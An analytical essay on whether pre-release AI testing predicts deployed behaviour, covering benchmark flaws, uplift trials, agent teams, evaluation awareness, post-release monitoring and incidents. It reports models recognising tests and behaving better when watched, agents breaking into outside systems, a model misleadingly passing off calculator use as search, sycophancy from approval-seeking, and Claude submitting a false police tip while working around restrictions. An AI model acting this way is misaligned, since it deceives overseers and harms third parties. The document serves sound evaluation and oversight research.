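Flawed test items can affect how AI agents rank much more than they affect average scores. *PAIChecker* (2026) identified 68 tasks in a coding benchmark where the written problem did not match the code change used for grading. Removing them raised agents' pass rates by only 2.8 percentage points on average, but it changed the rank of 64% of the agents. Either version of the benchmark would give a rough idea of what agents can do, but the flawed tasks could lead a buyer to pick the wrong one of two similar agents.

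*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company's goals, but not, for instance, whether it helps users check its answers. Companies might say they don't need benchmarks because they measure their products in use, but a company can have billions of usage records and still not know whether its safety tests predicted anything.

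### Wording and setup

Levy and Perl found that trivially rewording requests produced swings of 5 to 20 percentage points in most models. Most refusal benchmarks could not detect these swings because, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes, they score each request separately and never compare a model's answers to different wordings of the same request.

Many safety tests use a second AI model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and their results also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reworded these instructions without changing their meaning, and the measured share of harmful answers moved by 10.8 percentage points on average, and by more than 20 in some cases. The average harmful share was only about 11% to 14%, so a developer could make a model look nearly harmless, or twice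 as harmful, without changing the model.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes similar problems in tests of whether models would commit murder or smuggle out data in invented scenarios. One grader reported about twice as many murders as it should have. In another comparison, a gap of 0.083 shrank to 0.002 once the researchers measured both sides in the same session. A regulator can address much of this by specifying the grader's exact wording, testing rival models together and asking for a range of results. These steps make scores repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

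Companies also give a model standing instructions, called a system prompt, and a customer's prompt may differ from the tester's. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates two abilities that a refusal rate mixes together: telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and refusing when in doubt. System prompts mainly changed the second. In the standard model of such decisions, each request gives an impression of danger that varies along a bell curve, and the model refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold $k$:

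$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{unsafe}) = 1 - \Phi(k - d'), \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{safe}) = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, and $d'$ is how far apart the unsafe and safe requests lie on average. Suppose $d' = 2$ and the tester's prompt puts the threshold at 1. The model then refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones. If a customer's more permissive prompt raises the threshold to 1.5, the model refuses 69% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones. The laboratory's refusal rate for unsafe requests was 15 percentage points too high for this customer, but $d'$ has not changed. A regulator comparing models should probably ask for both the refusal rate and $d'$, since $d'$ is more likely to carry over from one product to another.

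Changing what a request says can have even larger effects. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) edited requests for help with research fraud and showed both versions to eight models. Changing the type of request raised refusals from 52% to 88%, and stating the facts that the requester wanted to hide raised them from 49% to 65%. It is reasonable for a model to react to such changes, but testers whose requests openly state the wrongdoing will overestimate how often the model refuses people who leave it out.

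The software around a model can affect its results more than any wording. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, scored differently on two setups. On the standard setup, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7% at a cost of about $26,000. On the adapted setup, the software also kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup. OpenAI's *How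 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that low score to the lack of the same two features.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies, and it now publishes both scores. A regulator who wants to know what customers can do with a model should care more about the adapted setup, because customers can use those features. If a test of a dangerous ability showed a similar gap, a developer could report 63% for a model that scores nearly 100% in the developer's own product. ARC-AGI-3 tests only puzzle-solving, so the gap for dangerous abilities may be larger or smaller.

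### Whether AI helps people do harm

Human uplift studies are meant to measure how much AI helps amateurs with dangerous tasks. They compare people who have access to AI with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt, without instruction, five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters.

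Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. It would have needed roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

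*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a computer-based study, gives a very different impression. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices worked on problems for up to 13 hours. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

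Part of the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 is probably due to manual skill, which a chatbot can describe but not supply. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often gave wrong answers at the planning stage of one task. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the lack of manual skill will be slower to go away. Nobody will know how much each problem held people back until someone repeats the laboratory trial.

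Repeating the trial takes time, since it began in June 2025 and the paper appeared almost eight months later, in February 2026. Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI alone deployed four versions of GPT-5. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the long laboratory trial it supported. A finding of no effect may be out of date at the next release, while a finding that AI helps amateurs stays useful for longer, because later models will probably help at least as much unless their safeguards improve.

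In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 researchers who run such trials described several problems besides speed. A developer may update the model halfway through, so that early and late participants receive different treatments. Researchers can prevent this by freezing one version for the length of the trial, but their results then apply to an old model. It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI, because everyday software now includes it. The trials they discussed had a median of only 110 participants, and the researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 trials because of security or commercial concerns.

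### Teams of agents

Developers mostly test one model at a time, but businesses increasingly use several agents together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

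The agents could not meet both goals. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody without sepsis. The agents had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers compared their choices over about 30 runs for each model and setup.

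Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points a team's average safety score was above or below a single agent's. The second task was to build a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
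| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A regulator therefore can't estimate a team's score by subtracting a fixed amount from a single agent's score.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours. They did not vary the behaviours experimentally, and an AI model labelled the transcripts, so this is good evidence but not proof.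 On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less well.

Group chats and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it.

The study covers only Claude models, and its tasks force a conflict that many real jobs don't have. The teams' work also wasn't simply worse, since a program that treats fewer patients saves money. But a hospital that had seen only the single agent's results would have had no reason to expect a team to choose so differently.

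### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will overstate its safety. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured this at OpenAI by comparing GPT-5.2's ordinary ChatGPT conversations with its transcripts from standard tests:

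| Sign of evaluation awareness | Ordinary conversations | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that this is an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about how someone will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The first row shows what the model can work out when asked. The second is closer to showing what it considers unprompted, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. Neither row shows how often recognition changes behaviour, but Williams and colleagues found that in alignment tests, a monitor more often judged that awareness had affected the model's decisions.

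The effect on a clean result can be large. Let $u$ be the chance, before testing, that a model is unsafe, $t$ the chance that the test catches an unsafe model that behaves normally, and $a$ the chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well because of it. If safe models always pass, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{u\,[1 - t(1-a)]}{u\,[1 - t(1-a)] + (1-u)}$$

Suppose $u$ is 10% and $t$ is 90%. If unsafe models never adjust their behaviour when tested, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 10% to 1.1%. If they adjust half the time, the chance falls only to 5.8%. If they adjust 90% of the time, it falls only to 9.2%, so the test is hardly worth running. More trials of the same kind do not help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

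A bad result remains more informative than a good one, but it can also mislead, because a model may misbehave in a scenario it believes is fictional. One way to estimate how much tests mislead is to test the same model under ordinary and more realistic conditions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does this for 22 kinds of misaligned behaviour. If a model misbehaves more under the realistic conditions, the ordinary test was probably too reassuring.

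### Realism against containment

The most realistic test of an AI agent would let it work on the open internet, where it could do real damage. In 2026, a model breached Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, according to the podcast Barely Possible. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems during tests that year, and Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

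That was a sensible precaution, but it makes tests less realistic. Testers now have to imitate websites, user accounts and other people's servers, and an imitation includes only what its builders thought of. The model may also detect that it is in a test from a broken link or an online shop with no other customers. The break-ins were informative partly because the systems were real. A sealed copy might have lacked the weakness that the model exploited, and then nobody would have learned that the model would exploit it.

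Williams and colleagues tried to recover some of the realism without the danger. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using the company's coding agent and had a second AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They then gave another model a real and a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the wrong one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

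This result is impressive for routine coding but less reassuring about break-ins, because a simulator that learns from past records has few relevant ones to draw on when an agent attacks a server that no earlier agent attacked. The judge was also a version of GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might notice differences it missed.

Developers can also build new tests from past incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one based on the Hugging Face incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test can therefore catch the problem, but Astra's result is harder to interpret without knowing how many trials there were or whether Astra recognised the test. Mowshowitz writes that mission creep is common in the later GPT-6.2,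 though the evidence is mainly users' impressions and the behaviour is much milder than hacking.

### Forecasts from real conversations

The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use comes from the same OpenAI study. Williams and colleagues worked with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four versions of GPT-5. Their method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
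2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions, the forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual tests also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time and the usual tests 54%, little better than chance. OpenAI had built those tests from real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but a model's score on them is apparently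 a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a failure.

Most of the forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At a billion replies a day, a service would have 352,000 cases a day instead of the forecast 17,000.

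To find the source of such errors, the researchers later ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. This lets them split the error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \frac{\text{test rate on old conversations}}{\text{test rate on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{test rate on new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first factor measures the effect of changes in what users ask, and the second measures the effect of differences between the test setup and the product. The largest errors came mainly from the second. If the test setup had copied the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for supporters of testing, because engineers can improve a test setup more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

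However, a much simpler forecast did nearly as well. It assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, this forecast beat the simulation in 9 of 20 categories, and the simulation was no better overall. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much. For a minor update, a regulator could learn a good deal from the old model's record alone.

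The agreement between forecast and outcome also does not show that the grader was accurate. If a grader misses half of all lies both before and after release, the forecast will match the later measurement, but both will be too low. The sample left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. It was also unlikely to include rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

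Outsiders can run a weaker version of the same test. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time. A regulator with access to a company's recent conversations would get noticeably better forecasts than an independent researcher.

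### Which risks tests predict

Tests before release predict behaviour in use best when failures are common, visible in the answer itself and likely to arise in the same sorts of conversation as before. They predict it less well as more of the harm depends on people, other agents or outside systems.

| Kind of risk | How well tests predict it | What would improve the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Common failures in ordinary chat | Fairly well, usually within a factor of five | A test setup that matches the product |
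| Effects of a minor update | Fairly well, often from the old model's record | Recent conversations and a fixed grader |
| Misuse that takes practical skill | Poorly, and slowly | Larger trials, repeated with new models |
| Failures of agent teams | Poorly if testers try only one agent | Tests of the whole team on its real task |
| Damage to outside systems | Poorly in a sealed test | Better simulations, built partly from past incidents |
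| Rare catastrophes | Hardly at all from ordinary samples | Deliberate searches and separate risk models |
| Misbehaviour that a model avoids when it recognises a test | Unknown | Tests that the model cannot distinguish from use |

People who want a numerical limit are therefore right about a useful but limited group of risks, and even for those risks a regulator would need a safety margin. If forecasts can be off by a factor of five, a system's forecast should be at most a fifth of the legal limit. With a limit of 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the forecast could be at most 2. GPT-5.4's forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7, so the model would have passed, but its rate in use was more than three times the limit.

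## Whether a deployed system can be evaluated over its lifetime

OpenAI kept measuring GPT-5.4 after release and found that its forecast for calculator hacking was far too low. The later measurement will go out of date, since companies update their models, customers find new uses for them, and facts the models learned stop being true. *Drift* is the usual name for a change in a system's behaviour or inputs that makes earlier tests out of date.

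Most of the five views depend on someone noticing drift. A certificate is useful only if the regulator knows when it has expired, and a regulator who plans to withdraw bad systems has to find out which ones have become bad. Much of the necessary measurement is already possible for systems that a company runs on its own servers, but usually only the company can do it, and the company may be measuring the wrong thing.

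### What can change

| What changes | Who can see it | Whether an earlier test still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through an update | The developer, and customers if it tells them | Only as a rough guess about the new version |
| System instructions, tools and filters | The company that builds the product | Mostly for what the model knows, but not for what the system does |
| The software and chips that run the model | Whoever operates the servers | Yes, unless a fault changes the output |
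| The model, through a customer's fine-tuning | The customer, and the host if the training runs on its servers | No, since even harmless training data can weaken safeguards |
| The mix of users and requests | Whoever holds the usage records | Yes for each type of request, but not for the average |
| The world the system acts in | Anyone who checks the facts | The system behaves as before, but more of its answers may be wrong |

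These changes can be frequent. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year, all under the same name. Several companies may also share responsibility for one system. A hospital might buy a chatbot from a start-up that rents the model from a developer, which runs it on a cloud company's chips. None of them has all the relevant information, because the developer knows about updates to the model, the start-up knows about the chatbot's instructions and the hospital knows about the patients.

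A change in the mix of requests is the easiest kind to handle, as long as the testers kept separate results for each type of request. The new failure rate is then

$$R_{\text{new}} = \sum_c P_{\text{new}}(c) \times f_c$$

where $f_c$ is the failure rate that testers measured for type $c$, and $P_{\text{new}}(c)$ is that type's new share of use. Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of routine questions and 5% of legal ones. If legal questions rise from 2% of use to 10%, the overall failure rate goes from about 0.2% to 0.59%, and nobody has to run a new test to work this out. If the developer published only the original average, an outsider could not do the calculation.

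Changes in the world are harder to catch by retesting. A tax chatbot that gives last year's allowance is wrong even though neither the model nor the question has changed. If the testers reuse last year's answer key, the chatbot will get the same score as before.

Many changes are also harmless. *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems*, a study of what public bodies ask for when they buy AI, gives the example of newer cars, which may differ from older ones in popular colours and acceleration. For a self-driving car that predicts how other cars will move, presumably only the acceleration matters. Software can detect both changes, but there is no general method for telling which changes matter.

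### Weights that anyone can download

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw it, update every copy or watch how people use it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a workshop participant who called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If a developer fixes a dangerous flaw and the owners of 99% of a million copies switch to the corrected version, 10,000 flawed copies remain, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep theirs.

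Open weights are easier to retest than a hosted model because the original file does not change. Researchers can rerun an old test on the same model years later, whereas a closed model might have been retired by its developer. But the result applies only to the original file, and other people may have removed the safeguards from their copies. Even an unmodified file can become more dangerous as people discover better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. A test before release therefore has to estimate the most dangerous system a skilled person could build from the weights, and a clean result shows only that the testers found no danger with the techniques of the time.

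Regulators could still get some information about open models from the websites and cloud companies that host them. These hosts can count downloads, and researchers can test a random sample of the modified versions that people share. Both methods would miss private copies, where the worst misuse would probably happen.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues wrote their report for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025. Two were small, with 33 federal staff at one and 26 outside experts at the other, and the third had 157 attendees. In all, about 200 people from outside government took part. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted what the participants and papers had to contribute into six kinds of monitoring:

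| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The right answers to compare with are often late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | The records sit on many different machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Companies know little about who their users are or what they intend |
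| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organisations do not track violations of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may appear in no incident report |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. This seems plausible, because outside researchers can attack a model from their desks but usually cannot watch people use it.

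Some problems affected every kind of monitoring. Participants said there were no trusted standards for methods, and that it was often unclear what to monitor or how to respond to an anomaly. Developers may not know how people use a model inside another company's product, and that company's logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share. Employers often cannot see what their staff do with AI on personal accounts. Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, and one participant complained that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage.

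Others said that vendors add AI features to existing products before buyers have worked out how to monitor them, and that human reviewers cannot keep up with a live system that has many users. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. The computing power and experts needed for monitoring are also expensive, especially when an AI agent works on a task for hours. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

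This is an inventory of complaints, so it does not show how common each problem is. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, before OpenAI published its comparison of forecasts with real conversations. Still, it is striking that the open questions for a technology that already had hundreds of millions of users include who should monitor it, who should fix the problems found, and how often to check.

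Some arithmetic helps with how often to check. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate by $\Delta p$, the system has $n$ uses a day, someone checks every $T$ days with a test that always catches the fault, and a repair takes $t$ days. If the fault is equally likely to start at any time, then on average

$$\text{extra failures} \approx n \times \Delta p \times \left(\frac{T}{2} + t\right)$$

A fault that adds one failure per 10,000 uses and takes a day to repair would cause an average of about 1.6 million extra failures in a service with a billion daily uses if the service is checked monthly, and about 150,000 if it is checked daily. In a hospital tool with 200 daily uses, the same fault would cause about 0.3 extra failures with monthly checks. Requiring quarterly checks of both would make little sense, although the hospital might still want frequent checks if a single failure could kill someone.

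### Ways to watch a deployed system

*Directions of Technical Innovation* notes that a metric is fairly easy to monitor once someone has chosen it. Software learns the metric's normal range and raises an alarm when the metric moves outside it. Tracking many metrics makes false alarms a problem. If a company tracks 50 metrics a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it should expect one every two days. To reduce that to one a month, it would have to cut the chance for each metric to about one in 1,500, which would make the monitor slower to detect real changes.

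The most direct method is to read a random sample of usage logs. The sample reflects the real mix of requests, so the rule of three applies, and a human reader may notice a problem nobody thought to look for. But a sample will usually miss very rare events, so a company that wants to find them has to search all its logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic did this after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Logs also end when the conversation does, so they rarely show whether the user followed bad advice.

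Automated classifiers can read everything, but they make mistakes. A company can correct for these by having people check a small random sample. In a simplified version of a method called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which *CENTRY* describes, the estimate is

$$\text{corrected rate} = A_{\text{all}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - A_{\text{sample}})$$

where $A$ is the share of conversations the classifier flags and $H$ is the share in which people find a problem. Suppose the classifier flags 3% of all conversations. In the sample, it flags 2.6% and people find problems in 2%. The corrected rate is then 2.4%. If the classifier usually agrees with people, this is more precise than using the human sample alone. The full method also limits false alarms when someone checks the results repeatedly. But it works only for problems that the company has told the classifier and the human checkers to look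 for.

Privacy-preserving usage analysis tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, group similar conversations and show analysts summaries instead of the originals. A regulator could use the summaries to learn that the mix of uses has changed, for example that many people have started asking a chatbot about their medication. These tools cannot reliably determine what users intend or what happens to them afterwards. They also usually hide very small groups to protect privacy, which can hide a rare but serious form of misuse.

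A company can also ask the system the same test questions at regular intervals. This is the cheapest way to detect that the model itself has changed, but it provides no information about new users or new kinds of request. The scores are also noisy, and the company must run the test through the same servers and instructions that customers use.

Only field studies measure what happens to people. Researchers can follow users over time, or compare an office that has the system with one that doesn't. The Colorado trial made this kind of comparison and did not find the time savings officials had hoped for. Field studies are slow and expensive, and the company may have replaced the system before the results arrive.

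### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that left ChatGPT clearly more sycophantic than before. The chatbot flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

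The update had passed OpenAI's release checks. Its scores on the company's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it, so the company had to choose between good results and a vague warning, and it relied on the results.

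A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often like flattery, at least at first. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval could therefore do well on the test by flattering users, the same behavior that made it worse. OpenAI thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that each looked beneficial alone.

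OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. These changes are reasonable, but an outsider cannot easily check whether OpenAI gives testers' concerns enough weight, because there is no threshold to compare them with.

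Monitoring after release worked fairly well here. OpenAI spotted the problem within about three days because the effect was common and easy for users to see. Its account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice over that weekend.

### Anthropic's serving faults

In August and September 2025, some Claude users got worse answers although Anthropic had not meant to change the quality of its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the software that served them:

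| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| A configuration error corrupted the output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious coding errors from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely next word | 25–26 August | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

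Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August, as they became more frequent. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but staff did not immediately connect the increase to the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

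Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. They were also too noisy, and some arithmetic suggests how noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of $d$ in a pass rate of about $p$, using different random questions before and after the drop and accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, testers need roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

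questions each time. Suppose Claude passed 80% of the questions normally and 60% on the wrong servers. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so the average pass rate would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points, and testers would have needed about a million questions before and a million after. At the 16% peak, about 2,500 each time would have been enough.

A more specific check would have required far less testing. By looking at which type of server handled each of 375 random requests, engineers would have had a 95% chance of finding the fault while it still affected only 0.8% of all requests. They would have had to suspect the routing first, but a company can write checks like this for every component whose correct behaviour it knows.

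The 0.8% figure also understates how many people noticed. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If a user's first request went there, later ones were likely to go there too, so a few users had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A law that required regular sampling of logs would also conflict with user privacy. The compiler bug was especially hard to find. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the cause. After that, the same request could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

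Anthropic has built more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. Regulators who test models should do the same. The routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. An inspector testing the model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, even while some customers who bought it directly from Anthropic were getting worse answers.

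### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the test had the model make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the webpage did not include a description.

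Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited submitting forms. A person would probably have understood that a false murder tip was not allowed, but a monitor that checked only for violations of the written rules could easily have missed it.

Anthropic's test logs recorded the tip to the police from the first day, but the company didn't find it until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police hadn't noticed the tip either, because it had gone to spam. Anthropic told them on 7 October and published its findings two days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A stricter reporting deadline that began when Anthropic learned of the tip would have saved at most nine days, because most of the delay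 came before then.

This was one of the incidents that led Anthropic to suspend live internet access for its evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company is also changing how it trains its models, since most of the incidents in its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involved Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another safeguard, a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they take effect. The classifier might not have stopped the tip, because the test was supposed to use live websites and Claude could fill in a form without escaping the test environment.

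Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these incidents minimal, which seems fair for this one. But it happened in a test Anthropic designed, with a model it also sells to businesses. If a customer's agent did the same thing, the customer might hold the only complete record and have no reason to read it.

### Approving changes in advance

US medical-device law has a partial answer to updates. A company that wants to change an approved device significantly normally needs a new review, which would be impractical for software that improves every few months. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in December 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, and the agency published final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. It works like this:

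1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining a system that reads chest X-rays on images from new scanners.
2. It describes how it will collect data, retrain the system, test each new version and release it, including the scores a version must reach.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it approves both, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

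The plan sets the standard before anyone knows whether the new version will meet it, so the company cannot pick a convenient test afterwards. The FDA also avoids reviewing every update. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified and documented in the first assessment do not require a second assessment.

Suppose the plan allowed the X-ray system's detection rate to fall by up to one percentage point with each update. A system that started by detecting 95% of cases could fall to 85% after ten updates without breaking the plan. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every version with a fixed minimum instead of with the previous version.

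A general-purpose model is a much worse fit, because it has no intended use narrow enough to test fully. If OpenAI had written a plan in early 2025 based on the tests it then used, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might well have qualified. A plan could require a slower release, which would have limited the damage. Giving the update to 1% of OpenAI's 500 million weekly users for the first week would have exposed about five million people. But OpenAI had already tried the update on a small group and considered the results positive, so a slow release helps only if the developer measures the relevant behavior.

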